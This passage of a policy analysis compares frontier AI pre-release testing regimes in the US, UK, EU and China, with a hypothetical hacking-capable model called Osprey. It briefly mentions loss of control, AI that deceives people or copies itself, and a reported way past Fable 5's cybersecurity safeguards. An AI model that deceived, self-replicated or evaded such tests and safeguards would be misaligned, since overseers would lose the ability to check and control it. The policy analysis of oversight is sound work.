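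### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would require developers to test their most capable models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. Developers would publish the results and report on their overall risks every six months. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would have access to the models and the unredacted reports and would publish a review.

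As in the FRONTIER Act, the outside review is tied to a regular report and need not come before each launch. What Anthropic adds is a menu of ways to "block or deter" unsafe releases. Under one approach, a government agency could act in any of these situations:

- The developer had not completed the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
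- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. The agency could restrict a model already on sale only in extreme cases. So if an evaluator discovered Osprey's abilities after launch, the developer might have to hold back its next model while Osprey stayed available.

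Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, one of which would let it act only on the violations listed above and not on its own judgement of a model's risk. A finding from a government test-bed would then have no legal force unless the government was also the official evaluator. Anthropic would like the government to be able to fill that role eventually, and says the government might even replace private evaluators. If a legislature chose both a government evaluator and the strongest remedies, the result would be close to a test-bed with blocking power, though the tests could still run on the developer's machines.

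### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the same day as the executive order. Unlike Anthropic's framework, it would require the government to test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities, its safeguards and the risks of the finished product, then recommend improvements, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to launch.

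Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would need access to classified computing, which could come from a dedicated government facility, another agency or a commercial provider. The plan therefore allows for a government test-bed but doesn't require one.

Publicity is the main pressure on a developer to respond to a bad result. It could work well for an ordinary finding, such as a filter that is easy to get past, but it would work poorly for a classified one. The blueprint doesn't explain what a developer would publish in that case.

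Two conditions weaken the requirement. It would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI doesn't say who would decide that. After that, if CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline rule addresses a reasonable worry, that a slow agency could block a model by neglect, but it would also let a Congress hostile to testing disable the requirement just by underfunding CAISI. A compromise, which the blueprint doesn't include, might be to let the developer proceed only if it had given CAISI everything it needed by a fixed date.

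OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies keep frontier systems off government computers unless they have been evaluated. This rule would penalize a developer for skipping the test, but not for a bad result.

Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, which may be why neither gives officials unlimited discretion to reject a model. Still, OpenAI's plan shows that a leading developer is willing to accept a compulsory government test, which companies might have been expected to resist.

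### S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The bill contains no approval step, although some press reports called it an approval scheme.

The bill's main rule requires developers of the largest models to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Energy Department and to give the energy secretary, on request, the materials the programme needs. These can include the code, the training data, the weights and details of how the company trained the model. Nobody may deploy a model without meeting both duties, and deploying includes selling it, publishing it or otherwise giving people outside the company access to it.

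Breaking either duty carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The largest developers could probably afford that minimum, but the bill sets no maximum. The fine also applies to a company that refuses to take part but releases nothing. The bill counts anyone who starts training a large enough model as a developer, so the duty to cooperate could begin long before the model was finished. The energy secretary could therefore ask about a model that the company used only internally, although the ban covers only outside access.

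The programme would offer standardised and classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. It would give each participant a formal report on the risks found and develop recommendations for containing them. The bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations. It sets no pass mark, and a bad report doesn't trigger the ban. If the department found that Osprey could break into company networks, the developer could still launch it after receiving the report.

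The developer might not even have to wait for the report before releasing Osprey, because the bill makes release depend on participation but never defines participation. On a narrow reading, participating means enrolling and answering requests, so the developer could release Osprey while the tests were still running. On a broader reading, it also means letting the department finish the tests. The department would presumably prefer the broader reading, and a court might have to decide.

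The vagueness could also hurt developers. The energy secretary can request whatever is necessary for the programme, with no limit on how often or how late. A developer that hasn't answered the latest request isn't in compliance and can't release its model. An official who wanted to delay Osprey could keep asking for more, and the bill provides no special appeal procedure.

The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the text doesn't delay the ban until then. Read literally, it would require developers to take part in a programme that didn't yet exist. Because "deploy" includes providing access, the ban might also cover models that were already on sale. These look like drafting problems that a committee could fix.

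The bill also doesn't specify whose computers would run the tests. The power to demand weights suggests that the sponsors had government machines in mind, and the Energy Department has suitable laboratories. But the department could equally test through the developer's servers or use outside assessors, as the bill encourages. The bill appropriates no money and mentions extra funding only as something the department might later recommend.

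The bill's stated purpose, to give Congress evidence for future regulation, helps explain these omissions. S. 2938 would in effect create a compulsory study of frontier models, and companies that refused to take part would face a sales ban. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification and licensing. The secretary would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, among them nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

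The Congressional Research Service mentions another bill that would require an evaluation before release, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), but that bill is mainly about discrimination.

### Senate talks on a power to block

A bill under negotiation in the Senate in September 2026 would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block releases would go further than S. 2938. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

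The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Negotiators were considering whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The senators had published no text, and the accounts came from unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models. If the bill included that requirement and kept the power to block, it would combine compulsory government testing with authority to act on the result. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act each have only one of these.

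### The Fable 5 directive

The government has already stopped access to frontier models without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" and that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the department used its national security export controls.

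Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Presumably it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government did not publish the directive at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Most of what outsiders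 know about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety test because they only govern who may receive a technology. The department didn't have to show that the models had failed any published standard. The order formally left Americans free to use the models, even if the weakness was just as dangerous when Americans used them. But the order worked within a day, and a fairer procedure might have taken longer.

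A developer under S. 2938 or OpenAI's blueprint could legally release a model after a bad test, but the episode suggests that officials who had read the result might then turn to export controls. Companies could become less willing to volunteer for tests, since early access might give the government grounds for another directive. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the effect on companies' compliance.

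The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to cite another national security reason.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

None of these bills has become law. All of them will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending. The Great American AI Act was only ever a discussion draft.

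Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. In October she released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The change of control probably makes some form of government testing more likely to appear in a 2027 bill. But President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A compulsory test that doesn't let the government block a release may be the easiest version to pass, since OpenAI has already endorsed one.

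The table applies the four questions about mandatory testing to each scheme. The last column shows what could happen if testers found Osprey's hacking ability.

| Scheme | Must take part? | Government machines? | Must pass? | Public pays? | What could happen to Osprey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | The developer decides whether to fix it or launch it |
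| Executive Order 14409 | No | Not stated | No | Yes | Selected defenders may get it early; the developer decides on the launch |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, in private audits | No | No | Mostly no | It goes on sale unless the developer has broken other rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in private assessments | No | Not before release | Mostly no | The commerce secretary can suspend it if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
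| Anthropic's framework | Yes, in independent evaluation | Not required | Under some options | Possibly in part | The developer may face fines or a ban on its next release; in extreme cases, limits on Osprey itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | Government or commercial | No | Yes | The developer publishes the findings and its response, then may launch |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Not stated | No | Not stated | The developer receives a report and may launch |
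| Senate talks, as reported | Under negotiation | Not known | Possibly | Not known | The government could block it, and the developer could go to court |

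## How Britain, the European Union and China handle testing before release

Of the three, only China requires a company to get official clearance before it opens an AI service to the public. Chinese officials mainly check whether the answers are politically acceptable. Britain tests for dangerous abilities but needs the developers' consent. The European Union can compel a developer to give it access to a model, though not as a condition of launching it. Britain and the EU host few of the leading developers, so a company could respond to a strict rule by selling elsewhere first.

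### Britain's tests by consent

UK AISI relies on developers to let it test unreleased models, which companies voluntarily agreed to do at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute couldn't get access to unreleased models. The committee asked the government which models the institute had tested and whether developers had changed anything as a result. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had published results from joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

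Developers get free expert testing from the arrangement, and probably some political goodwill, but a company that dislikes the terms can decline to submit its next model for testing. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to access models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their use. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It stressed that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

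The institute has less trouble getting computing power than getting access to models. It has priority on the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that also serves university scientists. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with a combined theoretical speed of about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Even at a twentieth of that speed, it could finish the ten-billion-token test campaign in the earlier example in under a day. But the institute can run a model there only if it has the weights. The developer of a closed model can instead let the institute test it over the internet, on the developer's servers.

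### The American request to test first

British access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, says the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes "Because they're American companies" as a blunter justification.

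The security argument has some merit, since American agencies would get a head start on fixing flaws that a new model could expose. But the request delayed a tester that might have found problems the Americans missed.

Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the institute. British access may therefore have been weakening before the request became public.

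The administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal became public a little over two weeks after the request did. Developers could again share models with the institute before release without going against the White House, but Britain still had no right to receive them.

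### The December dispute over a legal duty

At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers in both America and China to allow independent testing of AI models before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). Metreweli wanted such testing to become as established as safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and to cover open-weight models too (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli warned in a speech (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

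The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty the next day. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also relayed a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could lead UK AISI to lose its early access. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted Reynolds saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

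Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than the coverage suggested. Metreweli asked developers to accept testing as a norm, and Reynolds objected to making it law. The officials' more specific fear is that companies might hide things from a body that can punish them, even things they would tell a friendly research institute. A legal right of access would make up for some of that, but inspectors might still lose the informal help that makes tests work well.

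Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is surely right about the law. His disagreement with Reynolds is about how the companies would react.

The government has sought more power over AI companies than Reynolds's remarks might suggest. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and order them to test their models. The amendment could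 cover a developer whose model is used by an energy company or data centre, because the developer would count as a critical supplier.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. Neither account describes a rule requiring models to be tested before sale.

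Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and the government wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed that the compact cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of acting in Britain before the talks finish.

### What the EU's AI Office can test

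The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in some American laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will.

The developer must then arrange tests of the model, including by having people attack it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations, even though the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

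A voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers who sign it promise to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise to send a safety report by the time of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In some cases they can send an interim report and complete it up to 15 working days later. They don't need the office to approve the report before they release the model.

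The AI Office can also test a model itself. Article 92 of the Act allows this in two situations:

- The office has asked the developer for information, and the answers are not enough to show whether it is following the law.
- The office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including source code. If the tests raise serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores these requirements risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules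 since 2 August 2026.

The EU can already reverse a release because of what officials found, a power that S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, does not grant. But the EU's powers are poorly suited to testing before release, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The AI Office therefore has at best an unclear claim to authority over an unreleased model. Osprey's developer could test the model, send in its report and launch in March. The AI Office might then receive an alert, test Osprey in April and have it withdrawn in May, which would be too late if the developer had published the weights.

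### Europe's public facilities and the Digital Omnibus

The EU funds several kinds of facility whose names suggest a government test-bed. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities let companies try out AI products in realistic settings, such as farms, hospitals, factories and cities. A maker of weeding robots might use one to find out whether its machine can tell a weed from a crop. Companies use these facilities voluntarily, and a poor result has no legal effect.

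AI Factories are closer to the research clouds described earlier. They combine supercomputers with technical support so that European start-ups, small companies and scientists can train and adapt models. Their main purpose is to help Europe build AI, and their role does not include examining models. The AI Office could run evaluations on the computers if it had the weights and an agreement to use the machines.

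The AI Act also requires the Commission to designate "testing support structures", which give technical advice to the authorities that enforce the law. These structures come closest to a public laboratory for AI regulation, but they have no power of their own over releases.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would require certain "high-risk" AI systems to be tested before sale. The Commission would organise the testing or pass the work to approved private bodies, and the provider would pay a fee. This superficially resembles the scheme that some US senators want.

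The duty covers only AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use. It applies when the same company made both the product and the general-purpose model inside it, or when the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The product must also belong to a class that already needs an outside assessment under the Act, which in practice mainly means some biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The assessment checks whether the product meets the Act's requirements. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model wouldn't need this assessment merely because the model is powerful.

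None of these laws, facilities or proposed amendments makes a government test a condition for releasing a general-purpose model in the EU.

### China's security assessment and filing

China's rules apply to services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". Officials read those phrases broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover risks from developing a model or using it internally.

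The provider does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it, then sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with material such as its blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and the national administration makes the final decision. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), reported that they put batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies. By the end of 2024 the administration had registered 302 services.

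TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the assessment must cover. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting the overthrow of the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The document sets numerical pass marks for the main tests. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

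| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

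Because of the last test, providers can't pass by making a model refuse everything sensitive. The test includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture.

These tests would be a weak check on dangerous abilities. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. The assessor also tests the model in normal use, with its refusals in place, and does not have to find out what it could do without them. Osprey could pass with its hacking ability intact if it handled questions about Chinese politics correctly.

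Under TC260-003, providers should pay attention to longer-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself and AI that helps make malware or biological weapons. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control at more length. But the binding assessment has no pass mark for any of these dangers. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees a similar pattern in China and the United States, since both governments want to see powerful models before the public does, but stresses that China's system is closely tied to controlling information.

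China's example shows that a state can run a compulsory check, with a pass mark, on hundreds of services before they launch. The check is much cheaper than the tests a frontier test-bed would run because it involves no long agent tasks.

### Whether a country without the developers can insist on a test

China is a poor guide to what would happen if Britain or the EU required a test. It has strong developers of its own, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer the leading American models there, so a threat to leave the Chinese market would have little effect.

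*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law.

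Reynolds's worry has some basis, but the delays were less serious than they look from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could use the model from the first day. Delays became rarer, and the study found none for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026.

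The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the Act's rules for these models became enforceable. It also does not cover any law that requires a government test. John Lidiard, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of delay when they design AI rules.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority went further than delaying a release and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy is a smaller market than Britain, but OpenAI must have known that other EU countries enforce the same law and could follow.

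A developer has more reason to accept a national test in a large market than in a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $50 billion and releases four models a year, and that a country's test costs it $20 million per model and delays each launch there by six weeks. If the country provides 4% of its revenue, leaving would cost it $2 billion a year. If each new model would have raised revenue there by a tenth, the delay costs about $23 million per model, so complying costs about $170 million a year in all and the developer should stay. In a country that provides 0.1% of its revenue, or $50 million, the tests alone would cost $80 million a year, so it should leave. Small countries could avoid this by accepting one another's results or by paying for the tests.

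The calculation leaves out the developer's fear that other countries will copy the rule. That fear might lead it to resist even where complying is cheap. The calculation also suggests that a developer is more likely to delay launches in a market of Britain's size than to withdraw completely. Delays could still harm Britain, because its defenders would be waiting for a model that criminals abroad could already use.

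A national test also can't protect a country from a model that is on sale elsewhere. If Britain kept Osprey off its market, an attacker in another country could still use it against a British hospital. Open-weight models are even harder to keep out, since anyone can download them from a foreign website. A country in Britain's position can therefore require a test before a model is sold to its own customers, but it can't control whether the model is released elsewhere. This is the best argument for the G20 plan, although a government that would rather not legislate can also use it to justify waiting.

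The EU has a better chance of changing what developers do worldwide. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario in which Europe uses trade and the size of its market to influence how developers release models. A company that has already tested a model for the EU has little reason to skip the test elsewhere. It might also delay the launch everywhere to avoid releasing in Europe last.

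Even a large market can't get a model that the American government forbids a company to share, as the Fable 5 directive showed. According to the study of delays, American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is. If a British or European law required a developer to provide a model that Washington had told it to withhold, the developer would probably obey Washington and give up the European launch. A scheme that required the weights to be stored on European government machines would be especially vulnerable, because American export controls could stop the developer from sending the weights.

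## Deciding which models are tested and how long it may take

A testing law needs a rule for deciding, before testing, which models it covers. Ideally, the rule would depend on how dangerous a model is, but testers learn that only at the end of testing. Lawmakers therefore rely on facts known earlier, such as how much computation was used to train the model or the size of the company that developed it.

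### Three triggers and their mistakes

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. The table gives hypothetical models that each criterion would misclassify.

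| Trigger | A dangerous model it would miss | A harmless model it would catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S. 2938: over 10^26 operations | An expert hacking model that took only 5 × 10^25 operations, because it learned from a larger model's answers | A huge video generator that can't write code |
| Anthropic: over 10^25 FLOP, plus revenue or research spending | The same hacking model, from a start-up with $300 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget | A carmaker's driving model, if the company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
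| Executive Order 14409: hacking ability | A model that gives expert help with a pathogen but is poor at hacking | A model that solves the benchmark's puzzles but can't get into a well-defended network |

Small models have outperformed larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Models of this kind also do better when they use more computation on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count because it happens after training.

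Even counting training computation requires some awkward decisions. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to have an older model write practice problems, then 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model on them. The new model exceeds the S. 2938 threshold only if the computation used to write the problems counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to exploit such ambiguities to stay just under the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits.

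One proposal is for the law to cover large developers rather than particular models, with $1 billion of annual research spending as an illustrative threshold. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. The FRONTIER Act also varies its duties with the developer's size, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But a test-bed would still need a way to choose which of a company's models to examine.

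A threshold based on a model's abilities comes closest to measuring danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it meets the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities. The White House order partly avoids this problem by letting a developer ask for a decision during development. But the developer still can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know, and officials share their classified assessments only "as appropriate".

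The framework the administration completed in August hasn't cleared this up. It reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either term (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

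A law could use these triggers in sequence. Developers would first have to notify the government of any model above a low computation threshold, which is a small burden. A few days of automated tests, covering biology as well as hacking, would then determine which models get a full review. The video generator would be delayed by a few days, and the start-up's hacking model would no longer go untested.

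### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Training gets cheaper in two ways. The price of each operation falls as chips improve, and developers find methods that need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price falls by 30% a year and the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds. An ability that takes 10^26 operations and $100 million today would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years, at a cost of

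$100 million × 0.7^3 × (1/3)^3 ≈ $1.3 million.

By then a model with that dangerous ability would fall below both S. 2938's threshold and Anthropic's. Meanwhile, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost only $34 million, so many more companies could afford one. A threshold fixed at that number would cover their models, though most would be well behind the frontier.

Moving the threshold can fix only one of these problems. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the 10^26 figure was meant to rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to warn society about each new ability before it spreads. The threshold would have to fall if an ability stays dangerous however common it becomes, as help with making a pandemic virus might. But once a model with that ability can be trained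 for $1.3 million, a release test can't realistically reach everyone who might train one.

Changing which models are tested would be slow under S. 2938. The energy secretary can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. Anthropic suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense. Annual review keeps up with the field better, but it lets an agency widen its own reach, so Anthropic would put procedural and judicial limits on that power.

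### Updates, internal models and other hard cases

Most updates to a tested model should not need another full review. If five developers each released an update every week and every update took 30 days to review, the facility would have about 21 reviews running at any time. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for re-testing later versions but doesn't propose any. Anthropic has a usable rule, although it wrote the rule for system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and tests. A new card would be due in either of these cases:

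- The model is materially more capable than any the developer has released before, in one of the four areas of danger.
- The model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar or greater ability.

A test-bed could apply the same rule by running a day of automated tests on each update. It should compare the results with those of the last version that had a full review. If it compared each update only with the one before, and a 5% improvement triggered a full review, a developer could release ten updates, each 4% better than the last, and end up with a model 48% better than the one that was fully reviewed.

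A release rule doesn't reach models used only inside the company, so they need a different trigger. A sensible rule would have the developer notify the government and let inspectors in when it gives a model to many staff or lets it work on the company's own systems. Making staff wait for a government laboratory to finish testing would be less practical, since the developer has to run the model to find and fix its faults. Belfield would have developers give notice earlier, before each frontier training run, and this could eventually become a requirement for approval. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, but a report every six months could come long after the danger began.

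Publishing a model's weights should count as a new release, even if the model has already passed as an online service. Users can strip out the safeguards, so publication would meet the second condition of Anthropic's rule. Testers should try to remove the safeguards and assess the resulting model. But the rule shouldn't cover everyone who adapts a published model. S. 2938 defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system. A hospital that retrained a large open model to summarise patient notes, then shared it with other hospitals, might need to join the programme. A better rule would exempt the hospital unless the retraining added a dangerous ability.

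**Foreign models.** A foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States can face the same rule as an American one. If it publishes the weights abroad, American officials can't stop the release, but they can download the model and test it without anyone's permission. The White House framework excludes open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for breaches. A bad test result would justify such a rule better than the developer's nationality does. Testing Chinese open models would also be fairer to American developers of open models, who could otherwise face a test that their Chinese competitors avoid.

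A new harness, the software that connects a model to tools, can make a harmless model good at hacking without changing its weights. The training computation stays the same, so the change wouldn't trigger testing under S. 2938. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar problem with systems that run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel. If the developer sells the harness, its launch should trigger the same short tests as an update. If an outsider builds it, the developer may not know, so the test-bed should regularly re-test old models with the best tools available. A developer can't add filters to published weights after a bad result, which is a reason to require a wider safety margin before publication.

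### Review windows and late reviews

The executive order gives officials up to 30 days with a model, while S. 2938 sets no limit. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Two weeks is probably enough for automated tests and many agent tasks, but it would leave little time for an uplift study, which requires recruiting people and watching them work.

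Nolan reports that the administration asked companies to hand over versions of their models as close to launch as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but every extra day of testing at that stage delays the launch. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access to the model during the review, and Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. A developer could reduce the delay by sending an early version for the testers to practise on, then the final one for the official review. To be fair to both sides, the review period should start when the developer has delivered everything the testers need.

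A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may then release the model without penalty. The argument for this rule is that the developer didn't cause the delay and shouldn't be held back by it. The rule also stops an agency from blocking a model through inaction, without giving a reason a court could review. Automatic release lets a company promise customers a launch date and puts pressure on the agency to finish.

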